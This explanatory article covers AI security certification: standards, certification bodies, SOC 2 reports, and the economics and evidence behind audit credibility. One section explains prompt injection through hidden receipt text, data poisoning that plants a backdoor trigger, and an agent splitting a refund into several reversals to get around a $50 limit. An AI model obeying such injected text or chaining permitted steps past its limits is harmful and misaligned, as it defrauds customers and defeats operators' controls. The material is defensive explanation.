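# AI security standards and certification: how they gain value and how to prepare for an audit

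## What a security standard, an audit and a certificate are

AI security certification is independent confirmation that an organisation or an AI system meets a written set of security requirements. It is a form of conformity assessment, an older practice in which outside bodies check anything from carbon monoxide alarms to a company's quality management. Buyers can seldom inspect a supplier thoroughly, so someone many of them trust does the inspection once and they all use the result. AI certification takes most of its vocabulary and much of its method from the certification of ordinary companies and their software.

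### A company, a bank and a questionnaire

Pellworth is an invented company with forty employees in Leeds. It sells an AI agent for customer service. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. Pellworth's agent reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts, writes replies and can reverse a disputed charge of up to $50. Pellworth rents the large language model behind the agent from a big AI developer. It also trained a small model on old support conversations to sort incoming messages by subject and urgency. An American bank wants to buy the agent, and its purchasing department sends Pellworth a long security questionnaire and asks for proof of the answers.

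Under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, a bank that hands work to a supplier remains as responsible for it as if its own staff did the work. If Pellworth's agent leaks account details, the bank has to answer to its regulators for the leak. The regulators leave the bank some freedom over what evidence to collect. According to a passage of the guidance reproduced by Prevalent, a supplier-risk vendor, a bank "may consider" accountants' reports on a supplier's controls and certifications by independent third parties, where these are relevant and available, so it can use a certificate but doesn't have to. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), on third-party risk management (TPRM), bank trade groups call on regulators to support standards-setting and certification.

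### From the standard's author to the buyer

The chain that ends at the bank starts with a standard, a published document of requirements or guidance. The difference matters to Pellworth because an auditor can only audit against requirements. For example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the Geneva body behind many of the world's technical standards, publishes ISO 26000 on social responsibility. It contains only guidance, so no company can be certified to it, as *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), explains. The US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework is a similar case. CEPA, a policy research centre, notes that it has no official certification comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Pellworth can follow the American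 framework closely and tell the bank so, but it cannot get a certificate to show that it did.

A requirement is of little use to an auditor without an agreed way of checking it. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, divide the work into layers. Governments pass laws, standards organisations write the standards and then the procedures for assessing against them, researchers and industry build the measuring tools, and developers and auditors run the certification. Of the paper's two test cases, fairness in AI had received a lot of attention from regulators and standards bodies, while the reporting of AI incidents lacked legal mandates, agreed procedures and certification in most countries. Suppose a standard requires Pellworth to restrict who can change a model in production. This restriction is a control, a specific measure that reduces a risk. For two auditors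 to reach the same verdict on it, an assessment procedure has to specify whether they should read the written policy, compare the list of access rights with the list of staff, or try to change the model from an account that should not have that right.

A scheme is the set of rules for a certification programme. It sets which standard applies, who may audit, how auditors test and how long the result lasts. The body that writes and runs the scheme is called the scheme owner. Under the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020), the owner may be a certification body, a public authority or a trade association, and it may leave the daily operation to others.

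Pellworth's first payment, a small one, is for the text of the standard. Usually only a sample of an ISO standard is free. ANSI's online shop, for instance, previews the first pages of ISO (2020) and charges for the rest. ISO has no role after that. It does not issue certificates, so, as it points out, a company cannot be "certified by ISO", even though the phrase appears in advertising.

A certification body audits applicants and issues certificates. Pellworth chooses one and pays it. CertBetter's *What Is the Difference Between ISO Certification Body and ISO Accreditation Body?* describes these bodies as commercial organisations that charge fees and compete for customers. The certification body carries out an audit, a systematic check of evidence against stated criteria. It fixes the criteria beforehand so that its auditors know what evidence to look for. If it grants the certificate, it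 usually returns every year for a surveillance audit, a smaller repeat audit that keeps the certificate valid, and it does a fuller recertification every three years. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate in between.

The organisation being audited pays the certification body, which is one reason a certificate can mislead. Two safeguards are meant to address this. The first is a set of rules for certification bodies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015) requires bodies that certify management systems to be competent, consistent and impartial, and also covers audit planning, the certification decision, appeals and complaints. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers bodies that certify AI management systems. The second safeguard is accreditation, in which an authority confirms that a certification body or auditor is competent and impartial. According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*,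 the national accreditation body of the country where the certificate is issued usually does this. For Pellworth that would normally be the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). CEPA reports that in January 2026 UKAS accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) as the first certification body under its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001.

The certification body pays the accreditation body. The worked example in UKAS's *Accreditation costs* is for a small certification body in domestic energy generation, at 2026–27 prices before tax. The body pays £1,796 to apply and about £11,400 for the initial assessment, then about £10,200 in each of three years of surveillance and £12,200 for reassessment in the fourth. The total is roughly £56,000 over the four-year cycle. UKAS assumes in the example that it needs no expensive outside specialists, which may not hold for AI. Part of the fee pays for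 a UKAS assessor to watch the certification body evaluate a real client from start to finish. UKAS does this twice before it first grants accreditation and normally once a year afterwards.

Accreditation is voluntary for certification bodies, and ISO cautions that an unaccredited body is not necessarily disreputable. But the bank then has to assess that body on its own.

Accreditation bodies have arrangements to recognise one another's work. These matter to Pellworth because a British authority stands behind its certificate and an American bank has to accept it. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), has managed these arrangements, replacing the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, counts 156 accreditation bodies among the first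 members. For some years a buyer may see either the old marks or the new one. According to *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, a guide from the American accreditation body ANAB, the old marks stay valid during the transition, which ANAB expects to end on 1 January 2029 or later.

At the end of the chain, the bank pays Pellworth for the agent. It does not hire the certification body and has no say in the audit. It can check that the certificate is real by searching CertSearch, the IAF's public database, or by asking the certification body. It should also read the certificate's scope, which states what part of an organisation, or which systems and versions, the audit covered. The certificate gives the bank assurance, but ISO notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. If the agent does harm, the bank will have to rely on its contract with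 Pellworth.

### Self-assessment, attestation and certification

Pellworth could answer the bank without any of this. ISO classifies checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, the supplier examines itself, and the statement it then signs is called a declaration. Filling in the bank's questionnaire is a self-assessment of this kind and takes only Pellworth's staff time. An internal audit by a hired consultant is still a first-party check, because the consultant works under Pellworth's control. In a second-party check, the customer examines the supplier. The bank would send its own people to Leeds or pay a firm to go on its behalf. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user.

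Third parties issue both certifications and attestations, and buyers often treat the two as the same thing. A certification is a formal statement that an organisation, product or system meets a standard. An attestation is an accountant's signed opinion on an organisation's controls. It usually takes the form of a SOC 2 report, which certified public accountants (CPAs) prepare under the professional standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) describes SOC 2 as the report that most online software companies get asked for during a sale, often in the last line of a security questionnaire. Pellworth would pay the accounting firm, much as it would pay a certification body.

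The bank receives a different document in each case. A certificate is a short document stating that the organization meets the standard. A SOC 2 report contains a description of the system, the auditor's opinion and the tests behind it, and accountants restrict it to readers who know enough about the system to understand it. The word "compliance" never appears in a SOC 2 examination, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, although sellers of SOC 2 software often use it. A Type I report covers whether controls are suitably designed at one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, which makes it stronger evidence but slower to obtain. State boards of accountancy and reviews by other accountants, rather than an accreditation body, provide the checks on the accountant. Others can report a firm that ignores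 the standards to a state board.

In ISO's vocabulary, "attestation" means issuing any statement that someone has met specified requirements, so certification is a type of attestation. But software buyers generally use the word to mean the accountant's report.

### Certifying an organisation and certifying a product

Pellworth also has to decide what it wants audited. An audit can examine a product, a service, a person or a whole organisation, and a certificate for one gives little assurance about another. When auditing an organisation, auditors usually look at its management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews it uses to control a subject such as security or AI. The certificate gives assurance that this system is in place and follows the standard, but no assurance about any particular product or service the organisation sells.

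Certification bodies take some care to keep product certification distinct from management-system certification. BSI (2022) supplies one logo for certified products, such as carbon monoxide alarms, and another for certified management systems. Under BSI's *Management System Standard Certification*, the management-system mark "shall not be used on products", and clients must print the certificate number under it so that people can look it up. ISO gave similar advice more than twenty years ago, telling companies not to use such marks on packaging or in any way that might suggest that a product conforms, according to FMLink's *ISO updates guidelines for organizations publicizing their ISO certification* (2003).

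People can easily mistake an AI company's certificate for a guarantee about its model, since the company and its model often share a reputation. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. According to CEPA, these confirm that each company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks, but don't guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. Several of the certificates cover only parts of the company's AI operations. A SOC 2 report can be narrower still. For example, one report on OneTrust, a compliance software company, covers only its Certification Automation system for the year from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and gives no opinion on OneTrust's other products.

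If Pellworth certifies its management of security, the bank learns that the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and follows up on its own mistakes. Somebody still has to test the product itself to find out whether a hostile message can persuade the agent to reverse a charge.

Machine-learning researchers also use the term "certified robustness" for a mathematical guarantee that changing an input by less than a calculated amount will not alter a model's output. This is different from an auditor's certificate, and *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) shows that the guarantee does not establish that the original output was correct.

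### What AI adds to ordinary software security

Pellworth faces the usual security risks of a software company, such as stolen passwords, unpatched servers, or an employee who keeps too much data on a laptop. Auditors have long experience with these risks. The agent removes none of them and adds some new ones.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system obeys the attacker. Suppose a customer disputes a payment and attaches the shop's receipt. The shop has added an instruction to the receipt, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to close the dispute in the shop's favour. A person sees an ordinary receipt, but the language model takes in Pellworth's instructions and the receipt's text as one run of words and may act on both. Programmers can protect a database from a similar trick by passing commands and data through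 separate channels, but a language model has no such clean separation. Pellworth can filter what the agent reads and use a model trained to ignore stray commands, but these measures only make the attack less likely to work.

Poisoned training data harms a model earlier, while it is learning. Pellworth's own sorting model learned from old support conversations, some of which came from strangers. A stranger could send in hundreds of messages containing the same odd phrase, each written so that staff would mark it urgent. The model could then learn to push anything containing that phrase to the front of the queue. Cullen and colleagues mention such attacks, which either degrade what a model learns or plant a behaviour in it for later use, known as a backdoor. A reviewer who reads Pellworth's program code will find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in the numbers the model learned.

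Those numbers are the model's weights. Anyone who copies the file has the whole model and can run it without its safeguards, or practise attacks on it in private until one works. Pellworth depends on the developer to guard the weights of its rented model, but it must guard those of the sorting model itself. An attacker may not even need the file, because questioning a model can reveal proprietary information, an attack that researchers call model stealing.

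An agent can also exceed its intended permissions without an attacker. Pellworth set a limit of $50 on each reversed charge. When a customer complains about a $200 charge, the agent tries to be helpful and makes four reversals of $50. Each one passes the access check, but nobody at Pellworth or the bank meant to allow the total. In cruder cases, a developer in a hurry gives the agent an administrator's login, and the agent can then open records it was never supposed to see. An auditor can see more or less what conventional software is able to do by going through its list of functions, but for an agent the auditor has to consider which sequences of permitted steps add up to a forbidden one, and there is no obvious end to that list.

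When the developer of the rented model updates it, the agent may start refusing requests that it used to handle, or be tricked by a receipt that it would have ignored before. A change log that covers only Pellworth's own work won't record the update, and any tests that an auditor ran before the update were tests of a different model. To the bank, the developer is a supplier's supplier. In their 2026 paper, the trade groups led by the Consumer Bankers Association ask regulators to make clear that banks need not manage such "Nth-parties" directly. If regulators agree, Pellworth will be responsible for noticing that the model has changed and testing the agent again.

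## What makes a certificate worth anything

Pellworth knows how carefully it built its agent, but the bank doesn't. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how this kind of gap can drive good products out of a market. His main example was used cars, where a lemon is a bad car that looks like a good one. Buyers who can't tell the two apart offer the price of an average car. That is too little for the owners of good cars, so some of them don't sell. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers lower their offers and more good cars leave the market.

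Some invented figures show how the same thing could happen to Pellworth. Suppose 40% of the vendors of customer-service agents are sound, meaning that their security holds up in use. A bank would pay $100,000 a year for a sound agent and $20,000 for an unsound one. Because it can't tell them apart, it won't offer more than their average value to it, $52,000. A sound vendor spends $60,000 a year on supplying and securing its agent, and an unsound one spends $15,000. Pellworth and the other sound vendors can't sell at $52,000, so they leave. Only unsound agents remain, and the bank's offer drops to $20,000. The bank and Pellworth would both have preferred a contract at $80,000, but Pellworth couldn't prove that its agent was sound.

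*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that the AI market already works like this. Careful and careless developers use the same marketing language, so buyers discount all of it, and a developer that pays for safety teams and outside testing can't charge more for them. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and covers investors, so it is weak evidence about how banks buy software. The paper's point about disclosure is better. If Pellworth publishes a list of its agent's weaknesses, competitors, regulators and anyone who wants to sue can use it, while a rival that publishes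 nothing avoids that risk. Pellworth would be taking the risk even though the bank can't verify the list.

A certificate could supply the proof that Pellworth can't supply itself, provided that unsound vendors find it harder to get one.

### How far a pass should change the bank's mind

Suppose 1,000 vendors, 400 of them sound, all apply for the same certificate. Audits make mistakes in both directions, so suppose 95% of the sound vendors pass (380) and 60% of the unsound vendors also pass (360). If the bank picks one of the 740 certified vendors at random, the chance that it is sound is 51% (380 in 740), compared with 40% before the bank saw the certificate. If only 10% of the unsound vendors pass (60), the chance rises to 86% (380 in 440).

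At 51%, an average certified agent is worth about $61,000 a year to the bank, which barely covers Pellworth's costs, not counting the audit. At 86%, it is worth about $89,000, which is enough for sound vendors to stay in business.

The calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) derives a general test from the same theorem. A certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if sound firms obtain it more often than unsound firms do. Equivalently, certified firms must be sound more often than uncertified ones.

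| Illustration (1,000 vendors, 95% of sound ones pass) | Sound vendors certified | Unsound vendors certified | Chance that a certified vendor is sound | Applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% sound, 60% of unsound vendors pass | 380 | 360 | 51% | 26% |
| 40% sound, 10% of unsound vendors pass | 380 | 60 | 86% | 56% |
| 80% sound, 60% of unsound vendors pass | 760 | 120 | 86% | 12% |

A strict audit in a poor market and a lax audit in a good one both leave the bank 86% confident in a certified vendor. In the good market, though, the bank was already 80% confident before the audit, so the lax audit added little information. A bank therefore has to judge an audit by comparing how certified and uncertified vendors turn out, since good results among certified vendors may only reflect a good market.

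Refusal rates can also make an audit look stricter than it is. The lax audit in the poor market refuses a quarter of its applicants, yet a vendor that passes is about as likely to be unsound as sound. The bank most needs to know how often unsound vendors pass, but a certification body can't easily measure this because it would have to know which of the vendors it passed were unsound.

### What it costs to pass

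These figures assume that every vendor applies, but vendors apply only when they expect to gain from it. Spence (1973) studied a similar decision among job applicants in *Job Market Signaling*. Employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. The economists Kurlat and Scheuer describe the standard version of the model, in which education is pure waste but is harder for less productive workers to get. Education can still sort applicants by productivity.

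*Signaling, Screening, and Information*, a later chapter by Spence, puts the costs into symbols. For one group, *e* years of education cost *c₁e* dollars, and for the other they cost *c₂e*, with *c₂* smaller than *c₁*. Suppose employers pay a premium *B* to anyone with at least *e\** years. Education then separates the groups when *c₂e\** < *B* < *c₁e\**, because only the group with the lower cost finds the premium worth the trouble. The same condition for a certificate is:

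cost of passing for a sound vendor < benefit of the certificate < cost of passing for an unsound vendor

Suppose the certificate brings a vendor $50,000 a year in extra profit, and the audit fee is $20,000. Pellworth already has most of the required controls and spends another $10,000 of staff time collecting the evidence, so it pays $30,000 and comes out $20,000 ahead. An unsound vendor would have to spend $60,000 on missing controls as well as the fee. It would pay $80,000 for $50,000 in extra profit, so it doesn't apply, and the certificate therefore distinguishes sound vendors from unsound ones.

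Now suppose the auditor accepts written policies without checking whether anyone follows them. The unsound vendor buys template policies and coaching for $15,000 and passes for $35,000 in all. Both vendors apply and pass. When the bank realises that anyone can get the certificate, it stops paying extra for it, and Pellworth's $30,000 is wasted.

Unlike the wasteful education in Spence's model, a security audit can lead a vendor to improve. If the unsound vendor spends $80,000 to fix its security, the bank gains another sound supplier. The relevant cost is that of the cheapest way to pass while remaining unsound. In the example, this was $80,000 with a thorough auditor, since the vendor had no shortcut, and $35,000 with a careless one.

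The cost of faking includes penalties. If a vendor that fakes its way through has a 20% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost it $150,000 in lost customers, the expected penalty is $30,000. This raises the total cost of faking to $65,000, which is more than the benefit, so the certificate separates vendors again even though the audit is no better. But if more customers start asking for the certificate and its benefit rises to $70,000, faking becomes profitable again. The chance of exposure would then have to rise from 20% to about 25% to deter it.

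### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

Edelman tested his rule on TRUSTe, the best-known seller of "trust" seals for websites in the 2000s. A site paid up to $7,999 a year and mostly vouched for its own practices. It could then show the seal on its registration and checkout pages.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor to find out which sites deserved trust. The company's automated systems tested websites by entering a fresh email address into each web form and counting the junk mail that followed. They also used a separate virtual computer to install every program a site offered and scan for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

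His sample was roughly half a million of the web's most popular sites, according to a large American internet provider. By SiteAdvisor's tests, 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 sites without it. An untrustworthy site was more than twice as likely to hold the seal as a trustworthy one, so the seal failed the Bayesian test. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, promised free gifts, and a single registration brought 485 emails a week. Nearly 95% of certified sites were trustworthy, however, so a visitor who looked only at certified sites would have noticed little wrong.

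The seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness after Edelman controlled for traffic and the type of web address, and then looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. These checks matter because popular or complicated sites may be both more likely to buy a seal and more likely to fail an automated test. Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the people most eager to accept an offer are the ones it suits least. A site with a bad reputation, or none, gains more from a seal than a well-known site does.

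TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements could be true without affecting Edelman's comparison. When 80% of applicants are sound, the lax audit in the illustration also fails 12% of applicants, yet it passes most of the unsound ones. Sites may also improve before certification and still be worse than sites that never applied.

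A better defence of TRUSTe is that the two organisations were measuring different things. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy and required sites to disclose what they did with people's data, but didn't limit how much email a site could send or ban bundled spyware. Edelman accepts this but answers that visitors read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. A bank makes the same mistake if it treats a management-system certificate as an assessment of the agent.

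BBBOnLine, a competing seal run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It only accepted members of a local bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and it evaluated applicants in detail. Three of its 287 certified sites in the sample, or about 1%, were untrustworthy. That is too few sites to rule out chance, as Edelman's regressions confirm. The scheme had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later stopped accepting new applicants.

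### When the audited firm pays the auditor

Edelman could only observe which sites had the seal, but researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat changed the audit rules for a random half of the plants they studied. The state's High Court had ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit from 1996, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the court required audit teams to have relevant degrees and requalify every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years running. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

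Everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Some auditors apparently weren't taking all the required samples, since plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half continued as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so plants could no longer choose their auditors. Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20% of these auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year,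 the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulate matter in the air. Nearly three-quarters of the readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the researchers sent engineers to remeasure a sample of these plants, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit.

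The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. This makes it unlikely that the experiment had just attracted more honest auditors. Average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with almost all of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, since 39% of particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% when engineers remeasured.

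The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They argue that each part needs the others. Without rechecks, a plant could secretly pay its auditor, however well the pool paid. Rechecks alone would leave plants free to rehire lenient auditors. Random assignment would help little if the fee didn't cover the work. There is some evidence that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when that pay began. But every auditor in the reformed half got it at the same time, so another change at that moment could have caused the jump.

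Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by the research network that ran the study, software now assigns auditors at random across the state and plants pay a fixed price. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), from the organisation that funded the study, adds that on-site rechecking had not begun in 2019 and that officials were reading through the reports themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the statewide version works, because that version lacks the on-site rechecking that would catch a false reading. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but didn't change their rules.

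The lesson applies only partly to AI certification. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney ten days later and compare the two readings. An auditor of a management system judges policies and records, and two honest auditors may disagree about them. Tests of an AI agent are easier to repeat than these judgments. Another team could send Pellworth's agent the same kind of hostile receipts, as long as the developer of the rented model hadn't updated it. A central pool is harder to copy, because a regulator could impose one on polluting plants, but the bank can't impose one on its suppliers.

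### Competition for clients, and what works against it

Pellworth can shop among schemes as well as among auditors within a scheme. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser notes that audit firms compete for repeat business, which can affect how closely they look at the evidence. Promises of fast and easy reports have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2. Zeltser compares AIUC-1, a certification launched in 2025 whose owner also tests and insures the agents, with credit rating agencies. Those agencies charge the companies they rate, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

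This can happen without bribery. An auditor who gives a client the benefit of the doubt on ten small points is more likely to keep the client than one who doesn't. Duflo and colleagues mention a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. One charged the companies and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed most where the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business to lose.

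Certification schemes face the same pressure as auditors. Edelman cites a theoretical result that a certifier, under fairly general conditions, does best by revealing only whether a client meets some minimal standard. TRUSTe had about 1,550 certified sites at a time, far more than BBBOnLine ever had with its stricter checks. BBBOnLine was also slow, so its stricter standards may not fully explain its smaller size.

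Reputation ought to discourage this, since a mark that buyers distrust is worthless. But while buyers want a strict auditor, the vendors who hire auditors may want a lenient one, and in Gujarat an auditor could gain business by becoming known for leniency. Akerlof suggested that brand names could reassure buyers. TRUSTe had such a name, thanks to early clients like Microsoft and eBay, but Edelman argues that it diluted the name by certifying less trustworthy sites alongside them. A buyer can help by accepting reports only from auditors it trusts, which gives vendors a commercial reason to choose one of those auditors.

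Auditors would have a reason to be careful if they had to pay for their mistakes. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and it earned a fee only when it certified a site. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they fall short of reasonable care. He concedes that attempts to hold rating agencies and audit firms liable have had mixed results, and that certifiers would face higher costs and presumably pass some of them on. New York's attorney general took a smaller step in 2008, when he got the rating agencies to agree to charge up front. This stops a company from withholding the fee because it dislikes the rating, although it can still go elsewhere next time. AIUC's founders argue for their scheme on the grounds that an insurer would lose money on its own bad certificates if it covered the agents it certifies.

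Accreditation is the most common safeguard, and Gujarat's experience suggests that its worth depends on what the accreditor checks. Auditors there filed false readings for years under the High Court's sensible-looking rules on qualifications, rotation and striking off. The rechecks examined the results themselves. The closest equivalent in ordinary certification is the one audit a year that UKAS observes, but the auditors know they are being watched. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would add periodic reviews of whether different certifiers reach consistent verdicts, along with public-interest governance and disclosure of conflicts of interest. A buyer judging a scheme could start by asking whether anyone repeats the auditors' work and what happens to auditors who get it wrong.

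### How a certificate gains or loses value

Even if a new certificate is strict, buyers may learn little about most vendors from it while few hold it. If 20 of the 400 sound vendors in the earlier example hold it, along with two of the 600 unsound ones, then 39% of the 978 vendors without it are sound, about the same as in the whole market. The bank has no reason to reject a vendor for lacking it. If every vendor applied and the audit stopped 90% of the unsound ones, fewer than 4% of those without a certificate would be sound. As more vendors apply, a missing certificate therefore looks worse. Banks that never used to ask for it begin to ask, the benefit of holding it goes up, and vendors that had put it off apply.

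Spence described a similar loop in hiring. Employers set wages based on their beliefs about education, applicants decide how much education to get, and employers revise their beliefs after seeing how new staff perform. The loop settles when performance stops contradicting those beliefs. Buyers of security get much poorer feedback than employers, because an unsound agent may run for years before anybody attacks it and a sound one may still suffer a breach. The bank also sees only its few suppliers, so it can hardly work out how often certified vendors fail.

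Auditors should also improve with practice, but they have had little practice with AI so far. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's market for AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI systems are trustworthy, but says third-party firms are a relatively small part of it. Experience can also teach auditors how little work they can get away with. In Gujarat, auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if an independent team had recently rechecked one of their other clients. Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative, but it fits the idea that auditors learn to be careful when they think someone may check their work.

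Growth also brings a danger. In the second illustration, faking became worthwhile again once the benefit rose to $70,000. TRUSTe's record fits this pattern. Edelman used archived membership lists to trace who held the seal over eight years. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 2.2% of the 319 members in January 1999 were, as were 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. He had to judge past members by their present conduct, so the early figures are approximate. He thinks the first members gave the seal a good name and worse sites later exploited it while users were slow to notice. He also cites evidence that online shops with seals could charge more without losing customers, so sites had reason to keep paying for them.

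Zeltser, a security executive who has written about earlier certifications, is more hopeful. "New certifications start as claims and earn credibility through cycles of scrutiny," he writes. In his view, each cycle lets auditors compete, vendors learn and buyers ask better questions. He bases this on experience and gives no data, but the two studies allow a rough test.

Neither scheme improved by itself. TRUSTe's share of bad sites rose over eight years of renewals. From January 2003 onwards, it recorded 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Outsiders found the serious problems. For example, New York's attorney general took action against Gratis Internet for selling the personal details of 7.2 million users, after TRUSTe had investigated and cleared the company. Gujarat's audits ran for 13 years before the experiment, and the plants, the auditors and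 the regulator all knew that the reports were unreliable. Competition among auditors lowered both the price and the quality of audits.

These cases may be unfair to Zeltser. The shoppers who saw TRUSTe's seal had little time to investigate, whereas a bank has staff whose job is to read audit reports. But Gujarat's regulator had such staff too, and they had come to treat reviewing audits as a formality because they couldn't trust the numbers. The regulator oversaw about 20,000 plants and couldn't check them all itself.

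When the researchers added rechecks and changed who paid, auditors began reporting higher readings from the start of the first year. Scrutiny seems to make a certificate more credible when somebody repeats the auditors' work and when a bad result has consequences for the auditor or the vendor. Otherwise a scheme can age without improving. Zeltser's closing remark, that each new certification "finds its level" over several cycles, fits the evidence better than his opening one, because that level can be low. The bank shouldn't take much comfort from a scheme's age or number of clients. It would learn more from an independent comparison of vendors with and without the certificate, or from a list of the certificates the scheme has withdrawn and why.

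## How buyers' demand spread ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

Software buyers who ask a supplier for proof of security usually want one of two documents. One is a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, which a certification body issues after confirming that the company meets the standard. The other is a SOC 2 report, the accountant's report that Pellworth's bank might accept instead. Both are voluntary and spread mainly because customers asked for them, so they are the closest precedents for a new AI certificate that no law requires.

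### From a British code of practice to an international standard

In the early 1990s a British government department and a group of large companies wrote down what they regarded as good practice in protecting information. BSI published a version in 1995 as British Standard 7799, a code of practice that set no requirements. In 1998 BSI added a second part, which set requirements for an information security management system, and companies could then apply for certificates. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, its sister body for electrical standards, adopted the code of practice in 2000 and the requirements in October 2005, as ISO/IEC 27001. They revised ISO/IEC 27001 in 2013 and 2022.

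Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company assesses its own risks, chooses controls to treat them, and compares its choice with a list in the standard's annex. It must justify in writing any listed control it leaves out. Because the standard doesn't set one level of security for every company, a hospital and a software company can both use it, but two certified companies may protect their data to very different degrees.

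A certificate can save a supplier a lot of paperwork. Suppose Pellworth has 30 corporate customers, and each sends a yearly questionnaire that takes two working days to answer. If a certificate persuades half of them to drop the questionnaire, Pellworth saves 30 days of work a year, and more as it wins customers. Asking for a certificate is easy for the customers, since the bank only adds one line to a form and Pellworth pays for the audit. Buyers can therefore require certificates routinely without thinking very hard about how much they can learn from them.

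### Counting the certificates

Most figures on the standard's spread come from the ISO Survey, a yearly count of valid certificates. According to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021), the survey covers only certificates from certification bodies that an IAF member has accredited. It counted 44,486 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates at the end of 2020, 22% more than a year earlier. Certificates for ISO 9001, the much older standard for quality management, rose by 4% over the same period.

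The count reached 71,549 in 2022. It fell by a third to 47,291 in 2023 and doubled to 96,709 in 2024, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024*, a third-party summary of the results. Published totals for 2023 differ by about a thousand, but all are far below the 2022 count.

It is very unlikely that a third of certified companies gave up their certificates in one year and that even more companies earned one in the next. Other standards show the same jump from 2023 to 2024:

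| Standard | Certificates, 2023 | Certificates, 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001, quality | 837,978 | 1,474,118 | 76% |
| ISO 14001, environment | 300,410 | 676,232 | 125% |
| ISO 45001, health and safety at work | 185,166 | 542,527 | 193% |
| ISO/IEC 27001, information security | 47,291 | 96,709 | 104% |
| ISO 50001, energy | 24,924 | 38,482 | 54% |

The apparent tripling of certified health and safety management in a year reflects a change in reporting, since demand can't plausibly have grown that fast. For most of the survey's history, certification bodies reported their numbers voluntarily, so if a large one didn't report, all its clients disappeared from that year's count. The 2024 figures come from the IAF's CertSearch database. An IAF rule of October 2023, Mandatory Document 28, obliged certification bodies to upload their certificates to it within a year. Johnston, in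 *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*, reports that they added more than 1.4 million during that year. Johnston has a commercial interest, because he runs the company that operates the database and sells subscriptions, but the timing fits the jump.

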